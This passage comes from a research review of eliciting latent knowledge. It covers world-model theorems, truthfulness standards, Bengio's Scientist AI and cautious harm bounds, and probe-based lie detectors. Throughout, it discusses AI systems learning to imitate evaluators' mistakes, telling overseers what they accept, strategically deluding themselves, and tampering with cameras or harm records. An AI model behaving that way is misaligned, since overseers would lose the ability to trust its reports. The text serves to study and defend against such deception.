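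The model also has to get only some facts right. Richens and Everitt recover only variables upstream of the reward, meaning those that influence it directly or through other variables. Friedl and colleagues' proof applies the error bound to every chance variable in the environment, which is justified only if the fact in question is upstream. The fact is upstream if the reward depends on whether answers about it are true. But in ELK the fact is hidden from the developers, so they cannot directly reward true answers about it.

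A fact that nobody measures may still affect the reward indirectly. For example, sunshine affects the temperature, so modeling sunshine can help an AI that is rewarded for getting temperatures right, even if nobody measures sunshine. But when the reward depends only on a picture, it isn't affected by whether the object is diamond or glass.

Richens and Everitt's theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average, so the best policy never depends on that variable. This restriction seems minor compared with the others.

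### Decisions, concepts and perceptions

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the part of the environment that matters for its reward. A system that only classifies images or answers questions may satisfy this, at least until somebody acts on its answers. The SmartVault AI doesn't satisfy it, because it moves things around inside the vault, and deciding on a plan that tampers with the camera influences the environment.

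Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove this assumption, and researchers have partly done so. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a procedure for recovering a causal model from an agent whose actions do affect its surroundings. The procedure requires optimal policies, and it doesn't recover how the agent's decision changes the variables it acts on directly. In the vault, those are the variables closest to the tampering. Their later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), gives conditions for recovering the whole model and applies the approach to sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments.

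The proof also relies on the assumptions of shared variables and correct perception that came with the definitions of honest and true answers, because it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same answer given the same observations. An agent that explains influenza by bad air from the marshes may have no variable for viruses, in which case there is no probability to compare. A referee who mishears "onside" as "offside" will make the wrong call even if he understands his linesmen perfectly.

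The comparison also assumes that the model an observer could reconstruct from an agent's behavior is the model the agent believes. In Richens and Everitt's procedure, the observer chooses the variables and works out what the agent's choices imply about them, but the agent might not represent those variables separately. ELK needs a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation, and a proof that good behavior *encodes* an accurate model doesn't show that the reporter will find that model there. Friedl and colleagues treat the encoded model as the agent's beliefs, which is a reasonable way to make the problem precise but also a substantial assumption about real neural networks.

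### Rewarding true answers

If honest and true answers coincide for capable agents, rewarding true answers might seem a natural way to train honesty. Friedl and colleagues show that this works when the rewards are accurate. Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the trusting referee earns a reward for each correct one. His best policy is to follow the linesmen, because he thinks they are probably right. He will sometimes miss a reward, but he can't do better by saying something he doesn't believe.

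The paper's two results about imitation apply if the evaluator is fallible. When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, an optimal agent is certain to imitate them. Suppose the video review uses a camera at one end of the pitch and regularly misjudges players at the other end. A referee who wants the reward should learn where the review goes wrong and make the same mistakes. If the mistakes are random noise, there is no pattern to copy, and honesty may still be the best policy.

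Even if every training label is correct, an AI may learn to imitate the person who wrote the labels instead of reporting what is true. For example, suppose an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who made no mistakes. Predicting the correct label and predicting the engineer's label earn the same reward in training. The two policies give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

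Greater capability doesn't help here, since a more capable agent is also better at predicting the evaluator. The honesty-truth theorem therefore describes what would follow if ELK were solved. An overseer relying on it would need both a solution to ELK and a model that met the theorem's conditions.

### From shifts to goals

Low regret under every shift is a very strong requirement, which raises the question of whether a weaker one would be enough. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their agent must carry out sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its actions do change the environment's state.

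To find the probability *P* that a certain action leads from one state to another, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can try to make the transition happen at most *k* times in a given number of attempts, or more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one or the other. The value of *k* at which the agent changes its choice reveals roughly how likely the transition is, much as the value of *q* did for the missing diamond. If P̂ is the estimate, then

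|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is now the largest *fraction* of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. The estimate improves as *n* grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any model.

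The formula also allows large relative errors for rare events. For an agent with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.075 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.001, it allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents that are imperfect, or that have limited horizons, need not learn low-probability transitions.

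They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee empty, but the method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. This suggests that the result holds more widely than the proof shows. It also shows that an agent can have a model of its environment that is accurate on average and still fail completely at particular goals, whereas the theorem about honest answers is meant to rule out particular failures.

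The main limitation for ELK is that the proof assumes the agent can observe everything, with no latent variables. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be as flexible in a partly hidden environment. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent "knows", since they prove only that its policy encodes a world model.

The paper also discusses a variation in which the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, which may be wrong. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the real environment, with the same error bound, so it recovers false beliefs as well as true ones. In the original theorem, the recovered model is accurate because the agent is assumed to succeed in the real world.

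Two papers from 2026 extend the result to hidden facts, and both results depend on what the agent's goals refer to. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a near-optimal agent must encode the real transition probabilities even if it can't see the state of the world, provided that its goals refer to that state. Such an agent might achieve a goal without realizing it. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For the SmartVault, keeping the diamond in the room is a goal about the state, and keeping a picture of a diamond on the screen is a goal about observations.

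*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent has low regret on average, rather than on every goal. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to certain observations. If its average regret is low, it must usually bet correctly when the odds clearly favor one side, and its memory must distinguish any histories that call for opposite bets. Low regret requires only the distinctions that the tests reward. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so low regret doesn't show which process is real.

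Nayebi's bound also shows that an agent can have low average regret and still be consistently wrong on some questions. Suppose average regret is 1 per cent and half the bets are clear, meaning that one side has at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. The agent can then put an average probability of up to 3 per cent on the wrong side of the clear bets. It might hedge slightly on all of them, or it might get 3 per cent of them wrong every time and the rest right. If that 3 per cent consists of the questions about tampering, nobody could tell from the average.

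### What an overseer may assume

The theorem gives an overseer good reason to trust honest answers in a system that people can fully specify and test. Suppose the vault is a small computer simulation with known rules. Its testers can set every variable, tell the agent about each change, and check every answer against the simulation's actual state. If the readings always determine the answer, and the agent's regret stays below a threshold calculated for that simulation, then its honest answers will be true, even when a person watching the screen couldn't answer the question.

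Under the theorem, if an honest answer is false, then the observations left the question open, the agent's regret was too high under some shift, or another assumption failed. Developers can investigate each of these possibilities. The theorem also supports the general expectation that better models will make fewer honest mistakes about questions that their observations settle.

High scores don't show that a given model has reached the threshold. Larger language models were more accurate on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty and accuracy separately, but that trend doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. The theorem doesn't give a general figure for the threshold, which depends on how many variables influence the answer, how many values they can take, and how rare the relevant observations are. To calculate it for a real building, the overseer would need to know a good deal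 about the environment, including how often undetected thefts occur.

The overseer would also have to measure regret on questions about hidden facts, which requires knowing the right answers. Testers can get some of these answers by staging thefts themselves, since they know where they put the diamond. But they can't stage a theft that relies on physics no human understands, so they can't measure the model's regret under that shift.

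## The view that oversight should aim at truth directly

An overseer who can't assume that a capable model is right could require its statements to be true as well as honest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard of this kind for AI systems that talk to people. It distinguishes honesty from truthfulness much as Friedl and colleagues do, and adds a third property, being *undeluded*, which means believing only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, so sincere errors come from systems that are honest but deluded. Evans and colleagues want rules that target truthfulness. They think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest too, presumably because a system that kept saying things it disbelieved would need a lot of luck to be right every time.

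### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every falsehood, and the people enforcing a rule won't always know which statements are false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent* falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Whoever judges the statement considers what information the system had, how well current AI understands the topic, and how strict the standards are in the relevant field, but not the system's reasons for making the statement.

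By this test, a football referee isn't negligent if he trusts nearly perfect linesmen and they make a mistake, but he is if he overrules a correct report because he imagines they were bribed. Similarly, suppose an AI sees a glass copy on video and says the diamond is there. If no current AI could tell the two apart on video, the answer is false but doesn't break the rule. If other systems would have noticed that the object scatters light like glass, the answer breaks the rule, even if it is sincere. The standard therefore requires only as much competence as the field can currently achieve, and Evans and colleagues want it to become stricter as AI improves.

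Proponents of this view prefer to judge whether an AI's statements are true because its beliefs are hard to inspect. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. A large system might also make false statements without any single part saying something it disbelieves, just as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat what other staff know to be false.

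They also worry about what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a sales assistant both for being honest and for telling customers that a product is safe, the assistant can earn both rewards by coming to believe that the product is safe. Like the cigarette executive who wishfully ignored the evidence, it would then pass a perfect lie detector. This is a good reason not to rely on honesty checks alone, since they could encourage sincere errors. In ELK, the danger seems smaller as long as the predictor learns only from its forecasts, but it would return if rewards for the reporter's answers also changed the predictor.

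### Questions without an answer key

Judging statements requires somebody who can tell whether they are true. Evans and colleagues say that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. Otherwise, they have to either penalize claims they can't verify or assume those claims are correct. The owner of a vault too complicated to follow faces this choice, so the proposal is weakest on the questions that motivated ELK.

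Training runs into the same difficulty. When Evans and colleagues wrote, the language model GPT-3 would generate the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because it had learned to predict what people write, and people write this. Evans and colleagues argued, speculatively, that a larger model trained in the same way would only be better at reproducing such misconceptions.

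Developers can instead reward answers that human judges mark as true, which removes the errors the judges notice. But a judge may mark a complicated false statement as true, and a system can then learn, like the human simulator, to say what judges accept. Friedl and colleagues' result about learnable mistakes applies here unchanged. Evans and colleagues compare the judges' eventual position to that of a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

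Supporters of this view reply that other AI systems could help the human judges, and that those helpers could learn from judges who had help. This should let people check more answers, although helpers trained on similar data may make the same mistake the judges need to catch. Supporters also suggest that researchers could make AI systems transparent enough for something like a lie detector. But a lie detector tests honesty, so for questions that nobody can check, this reply still relies on eliciting what the model knows (ELK).

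Evaluators could penalize confident claims and allow tentative ones on questions they can't settle, such as whether minimum wages cause unemployment. That seems sensible for public controversies. It would help the vault's owner less, who might hear every night that the diamond is probably there but that the system could be wrong.

Users could also ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of their own research would lead them to a different conclusion. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. Asking several questions on the same point can expose a mistake if the system's errors on them are at least partly independent. But a predictor that missed the swap bases all its answers on the same false belief, so it will also say that the object would pass a jeweler's test. That answer is still useful to the owner, because a jeweler can check it.

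### Treating human claims as evidence

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a system that wouldn't need people to label statements as true, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is supposed to have no goals of its own. The weight it gives each theory should approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the theory's probability after taking the data into account:

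P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The first factor on the right, the prior, is the theory's probability before any data. In this design it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start with a higher probability. The second factor is larger for theories that made the actual data more likely.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that good probabilities alone wouldn't solve ELK, because they may be probabilities of the wrong thing. A system trained on text could estimate very well how often people write "AI will never surpass humans" without estimating whether it is true. Scientist AI would therefore record only that someone wrote the sentence. Whether the sentence is true would be a latent variable, one possible cause of its being written, along with others such as the writer's intentions.

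Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a detailed specification for LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs enter the training data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. One record might be that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whenever a record contains a claim X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for that record. Training then adjusts the probability of X even though no example labels X as true or false.

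This is Bengio and colleagues' reply to the objection that there is no truth signal to train on. The reply works only if the system gives "X is true" its ordinary meaning, rather than something like "people would agree with X". They expect the system to settle on the ordinary meaning because one fact about the world can explain many records at once. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that fact accounts for trial measurements, doctors' notes and articles in several languages, whereas a theory that explained each statement separately would be much longer. They call this an assumption that needs testing, and suggest checking whether the system's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

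The argument is convincing where people disagree with each other or with measurements, as flat-earthers do, but weaker where everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose the vault's guards write "diamond safe" in the log every night. "The diamond is safe" explains these entries, but "the diamond looks safe on the screen" explains them at least as well, and it also explains entries made on nights when the object is glass. The system can distinguish the two statements, but the log gives it no basis for deciding how often they differ.

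### Accurate relative to what?

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the system's answers approximate the posterior and don't serve any goal. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the true theory isn't among those considered.

Bengio and colleagues also define an accurate predictor as one that approaches the posterior, interprets statements as people intend them, and rarely assigns an answer high probability when the posterior doesn't. With a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor fails on a question if it assigns an answer a probability above 95 per cent and the posterior assigns that answer less than 90 per cent. They prove that such failures become rare with enough computation, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask it. So if the posterior probability that the diamond is in place is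 99 per cent, a predictor that reports 99 per cent is accurate in this sense, even if the object is glass.

Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem also uses the posterior as its reference point, taking the probabilities of harm from it. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor likely to cause harms that would require many coordinated errors. They leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues also consider ELK only partly solved, because the network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

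Scientist AI would still give the owner a probability, not just a best guess. If it puts the risk of a swap at 40 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the owner can decide to call a jeweler.

### A guarantee about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently risky or capable AI should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Its developers would have to provide evidence that justified high confidence in its safety. The paper recommends approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification that defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed action could lead to one.

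For the SmartVault, the specification might say that the diamond must stay in the room. The verifier would then test each plan against the world model and reject any that let a thief take the diamond. If the world model cannot represent a thief swapping the diamond for a glass copy, the verifier may reason validly and still approve a plan that makes the swap easy. So a developer who has to justify high confidence in the system must also justify high confidence in the world model.

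Making the world model explicit helps with this, since a reviewer can check it for glass copies, but only if the reviewer thinks of them. Developers might instead let the verifier consider many world models and require an action to be safe according to all the plausible ones.

### The cautious bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics of that idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Each theory in their framework assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and to a proposed action causing harm. One of the theories, τ\*, is true, but nobody knows which. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm according to τ\*.

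An analogy for the method is a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who is right. But the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's estimate, so acting on the highest one avoids underestimating the risk. The drawback is that one alarmist can block everything. The solution is to dismiss members whose theories the data have made implausible, while taking care not to dismiss the correct one.

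To do this, rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let *K* be the set of theories kept, and let δ be the chance of failure that the overseer will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

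P(harm | action, τ\*, data) ≤ max over τ in *K* of P(harm | action, τ, data)

for every action and at every point in time. The proof has three steps:

1. Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, *W* doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next. The data can count against the truth for a while, but they aren't expected to.
2. A result called Ville's inequality says that a positive quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value, just as a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever multiplying a stake by ten. So the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior is at most δ.
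3. Otherwise the true theory's posterior always stays above δ × P(τ\*), and therefore above α. No group of theories has a combined posterior of more than 1, so the true theory passes the test and stays in *K*. The highest estimate in a set that includes the true theory is at least as high as the true theory's own.

The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also works. After enough data, the true theory, τ\*, has the highest posterior, and the risk according to τ\* is no higher than the risk according to the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Bengio and colleagues don't give a general figure for how much data is enough.

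### An example with three theories

Suppose the vault's AI proposes opening a delivery hatch, and harm means losing the diamond. Three theories about who is outside make different predictions about how often the motion sensor by the hatch will go off at night, so quiet nights are evidence about which is right.

| Theory | Prior | Chance the sensor goes off each night | Chance of harm if the hatch opens | Posterior after 2 quiet nights | Posterior after 5 quiet nights |
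|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cats | 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.626 | 0.738 |
| An amateur thief | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 0.297 | 0.246 |
| A professional gang | 0.2 | 50% | 60% | 0.077 | 0.016 |

Multiplying each prior by the probability of two quiet nights gives 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 for the cats, 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 for the amateur and 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 for the gang. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.647, gives the posteriors after two quiet nights.

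If the owner accepts a 10 per cent chance that the bound fails, then δ = 0.1. Any of the theories might be true, and the lowest prior is 0.2, so α must be below 0.02. We use α = 0.019. After two quiet nights all three theories pass the test, and the bound is the gang theory's estimate of 60 per cent. The risk is 1 per cent under the most probable theory and about 8 per cent in a weighted average of all three.

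After five quiet nights, the posterior probability of the gang theory has fallen below 0.019, so the theory drops out and the bound falls to 10 per cent. If there really is a gang, the risk is still 60 per cent and the bound is wrong. But if there is a gang, the first five nights would all be quiet only about 3 per cent of the time, and the theorem guarantees that the chance of the gang theory ever dropping out is at most 10 per cent.

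Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. An agent chose among ten arms and had to work out from the payouts which of 1,024 equally likely reward rules applied. Under the theorem, a 90 per cent guarantee would require α below about 0.0001. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every arm, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simple average over the reward rules.

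With larger values of α, the overall success rate was also misleading. The safeguard's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the risk.

### What the prior leaves out

The slot machine experiment included the true theory among those considered, but nobody can guarantee this for a real vault. The example could have a fourth possibility, in which a dishonest guard who never goes near the motion sensor will use the open hatch to swap the diamond for a glass copy, with a 90 per cent chance of success. If the theories don't include this possibility, its prior is zero, and no amount of data can raise it. After five quiet nights the system would calculate a bound of 10 per cent when the actual risk is 90 per cent.

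Leaving out the truth can also make a system very confident for no good reason. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that sees flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. As the flips continue, the posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty about each biased coin in turn. If the biased coins land on their favored side 60 per cent of the time, each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads-biased coin by 1.5. After 1,000 flips, it would be ordinary for heads to lead by 32. Even with correct arithmetic, the system would then give odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favor of the coin biased towards heads.

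One could give every theory some prior probability, as Scientist AI does by allowing theories of any length. Suppose the dishonest guard theory gets a prior of 0.001, taken from the gang's share. It predicts the same sensor readings as the cats theory, so the odds between them stay at 500 to 1 however many nights pass. With α = 0.019, the guard theory never passes the test. To cover it, the owner would need α below 0.0001, but then the guard theory always passes, the bound stays at 90 per cent, and the hatch never opens. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, but even if the diamond came back safely through the hatch on a mentor's shift, that wouldn't show what the dishonest guard would do.

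The 2024 paper describes a problem similar to ELK's central difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records harm. While the recording works, the theories make the same predictions, so the data don't change their relative odds from the prior. If the recording fails, the data favor the theory about records, because the system sees only the records. The cautious method can help before the recording fails. With a small enough α, it will probably keep both theories, so if the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can refuse the first action that would tamper with them. The method offers less protection against tampering by somebody else, which the system has no opportunity to refuse.

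An exact posterior therefore corrects the prior only where the theories predict different observations. For a perfect fake, the system's probability that the diamond is real is in effect an assumption about how common perfect fakes are. If that assumption is right, the probabilities are calibrated and the owner knows the risk, but the owner could not detect even a hundredfold error in it from the video. A preference for simple theories does not settle the prior either, because a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open.

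### What the approximation misses

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for something as complex as the real world, so the proposals rely on neural networks to approximate it. Small errors can greatly change the cautious bound. If a network in the hatch example put the gang hypothesis's posterior at 0.015 after two nights instead of 0.077, that hypothesis would drop out, and the bound would fall from 60 to 10 per cent three nights early. Bengio and colleagues treat this as another open problem, especially when an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

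The network may also never find the right theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Searchers can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure they have found them all without visiting every spot. The proposed remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have put forward, and to let it use more computation to find others. This should protect the vault against a thief who uses known physics, but might not stop one who uses physics that no human understands.

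## The view that a model may hold no settled belief on the question

The views described so far assume that the predictor has a definite belief about the diamond, right or wrong, when the vault's owner asks. But the predictor's answer might change with the context, its computation might not represent the diamond's location, or its concepts might not distinguish diamonds from glass. Such a predictor would be confused rather than mistaken. If an honest answer is the one the predictor considers most likely, a confused predictor may have no honest answer to give.

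### What an honest reporter could say

Suppose the predictor treats the diamond as present when it forecasts the camera image, but as missing when it forecasts the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty assumes a single subjective model, and this predictor in effect has two. An honest reporter could give both answers and say they conflict. If the owner is deciding about a particular plan, the more useful answer is the one the plan's forecast relied on, because it helps explain why the system chose the plan. Developers shouldn't let the reporter pick freely between the two, because a human simulator could then always choose the answer people expect, and every answer would match something the predictor believed in some context.

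A predictor might also forecast video by continuing patterns. If a bright patch has been on the pedestal for an hour, it will probably be there in the next frame, unless a hand-shaped patch comes near it. Rules like this could work almost all the time without any variable for the diamond. The honest answer would then be that the model has no belief about the diamond, but developers train the reporter on questions they can answer with "yes" or "no", which would discourage that answer. The reporter scores better if it draws its own conclusion from the forecasts. If the predictor has no belief to translate, imitating a human may be the best a reporter can do.

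Finally, the predictor might have a single concept, "sparkling stone," that covers both diamonds and good copies. An honest answer from the reporter could be that there is a sparkling stone on the pedestal and that the predictor doesn't distinguish diamonds from glass. This would be useful because the owner could send for a jeweler. A plain "yes" would add a claim that the predictor doesn't represent.

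### Telling beliefs from other representations

Even if a predictor has a settled belief about the diamond, it may also represent what others believe. To forecast a break-in, it may need to track what the thief and the guard think is in the vault, and perhaps what another AI with the same sensors would conclude. If one of these beliefs usually matches the predictor's own during training, a reporter can learn to read it instead, and its answers will be wrong whenever the two differ. A predictor could also consist of specialized parts whose opinions jointly determine what it does. A reporter might score well by reading one part that is usually in the majority, then mislead the owner when that part is outvoted.

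Some beliefs may not be explicitly represented. Someone who walks across a room believes that the floor will hold, though they may never think about it. A reporter may have to infer such beliefs from what the predictor does represent and how it uses it. But a reporter that is good at making these inferences may also attribute beliefs to the predictor that it doesn't hold. It isn't obvious how to tell a legitimate inference from an invention when nobody understands the system.

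Probes have related problems. These are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations. After training on other topics, their probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of sentences about scientific facts. But when Levinstein and Herrmann negated such sentences, so that "orbits the sun" became "doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original science sentences and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something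 that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than a general sign that the model took a sentence to be true.

More varied training sentences would help, but researchers can only use sentences that they can label reliably. Nearly all the true sentences in that group are also easy to verify online and commonly believed. A probe that had learned to detect "true and easy to verify online" or "true and commonly believed", rather than "true", would score very well in testing but fail on questions that people can't answer for themselves.

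Even a perfectly accurate probe might not identify what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast prices well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys stocks on the opposite assumption. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels could learn to reverse a model's consistent mistakes. Its outputs would then be true where the model's beliefs are false, so they would hide the model's errors.

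### Searching for knowledge without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method that avoids labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe's loss on each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

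The first term penalizes a probe if its probabilities for the two statements don't add up to 1. The second penalizes it for giving both a probability of 0.5, which doesn't indicate which one is true. The hope is that few things inside a model other than its knowledge behave this consistently.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this loss perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe would have learned nothing about the answers. The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Which one training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

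Farquhar and colleagues therefore made a different feature of the prompts prominent. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50 per cent), while many identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

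In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. It didn't state her opinion on the final question. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while other unsupervised methods remained mostly accurate. The probes that matched Alice's answers may not have been reading a representation of her beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could match her opinion in the movie reviews by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

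They nevertheless expect later methods to have the same problem. To predict text from the internet, a language model benefits from representing what different cultures, political groups and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own. More consistency tests therefore wouldn't distinguish the model's knowledge from those beliefs. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, but the SmartVault's owner doesn't have correct labels.

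In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been prompted to lie. A detector that read the reasoning reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, but Cooney had selected the models because their reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

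### Four standards for belief

If neither accuracy nor consistency is enough to identify a belief, several tests together might do better. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too.
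- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella rather than a newspaper for walking in the rain. If they alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The uncle's nephew fails this test, because the uncle doesn't act on the reversed predictions.

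Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy in their requirements for belief, even though people can believe false things, mainly because beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs explain this better than false ones. If a representation is usually wrong and the errors don't affect performance, calling it a belief explains nothing. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, which would allow for a model that someone had deliberately misled. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on much of the internet, and much easier to check whether it gets the capital of France right.

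They compare the accuracy requirement to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once the interpreter has worked out what the words mean, they can discover that a speaker is wrong about something else. Likewise, researchers have to identify a model's true beliefs before they can ascribe false ones to it. If a representation passes the four tests on ordinary diamonds in well-lit rooms, and then indicates that a glass copy is a diamond, the overseer has grounds for calling this a false belief. But the overseer can't tell whether a representation that is wrong about nearly everything expresses mistaken beliefs or no beliefs at all.

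Herrmann and Levinstein require the representation to be right in general, which leaves room for individual mistakes. This is less demanding than ARC's criterion, under which a model knows something only if it is right about that very thing. But an overseer who wants to use the representation on questions nobody can check must rely on uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity in language models. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's activations for affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

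### Taxi routes without a map

The SmartVault's predictor is imaginary, but researchers have trained real networks in settings where they know exactly what an accurate world model would contain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) converted taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the ride's origin, destination and earlier turns. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random variations, and a third on random walks through the city. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

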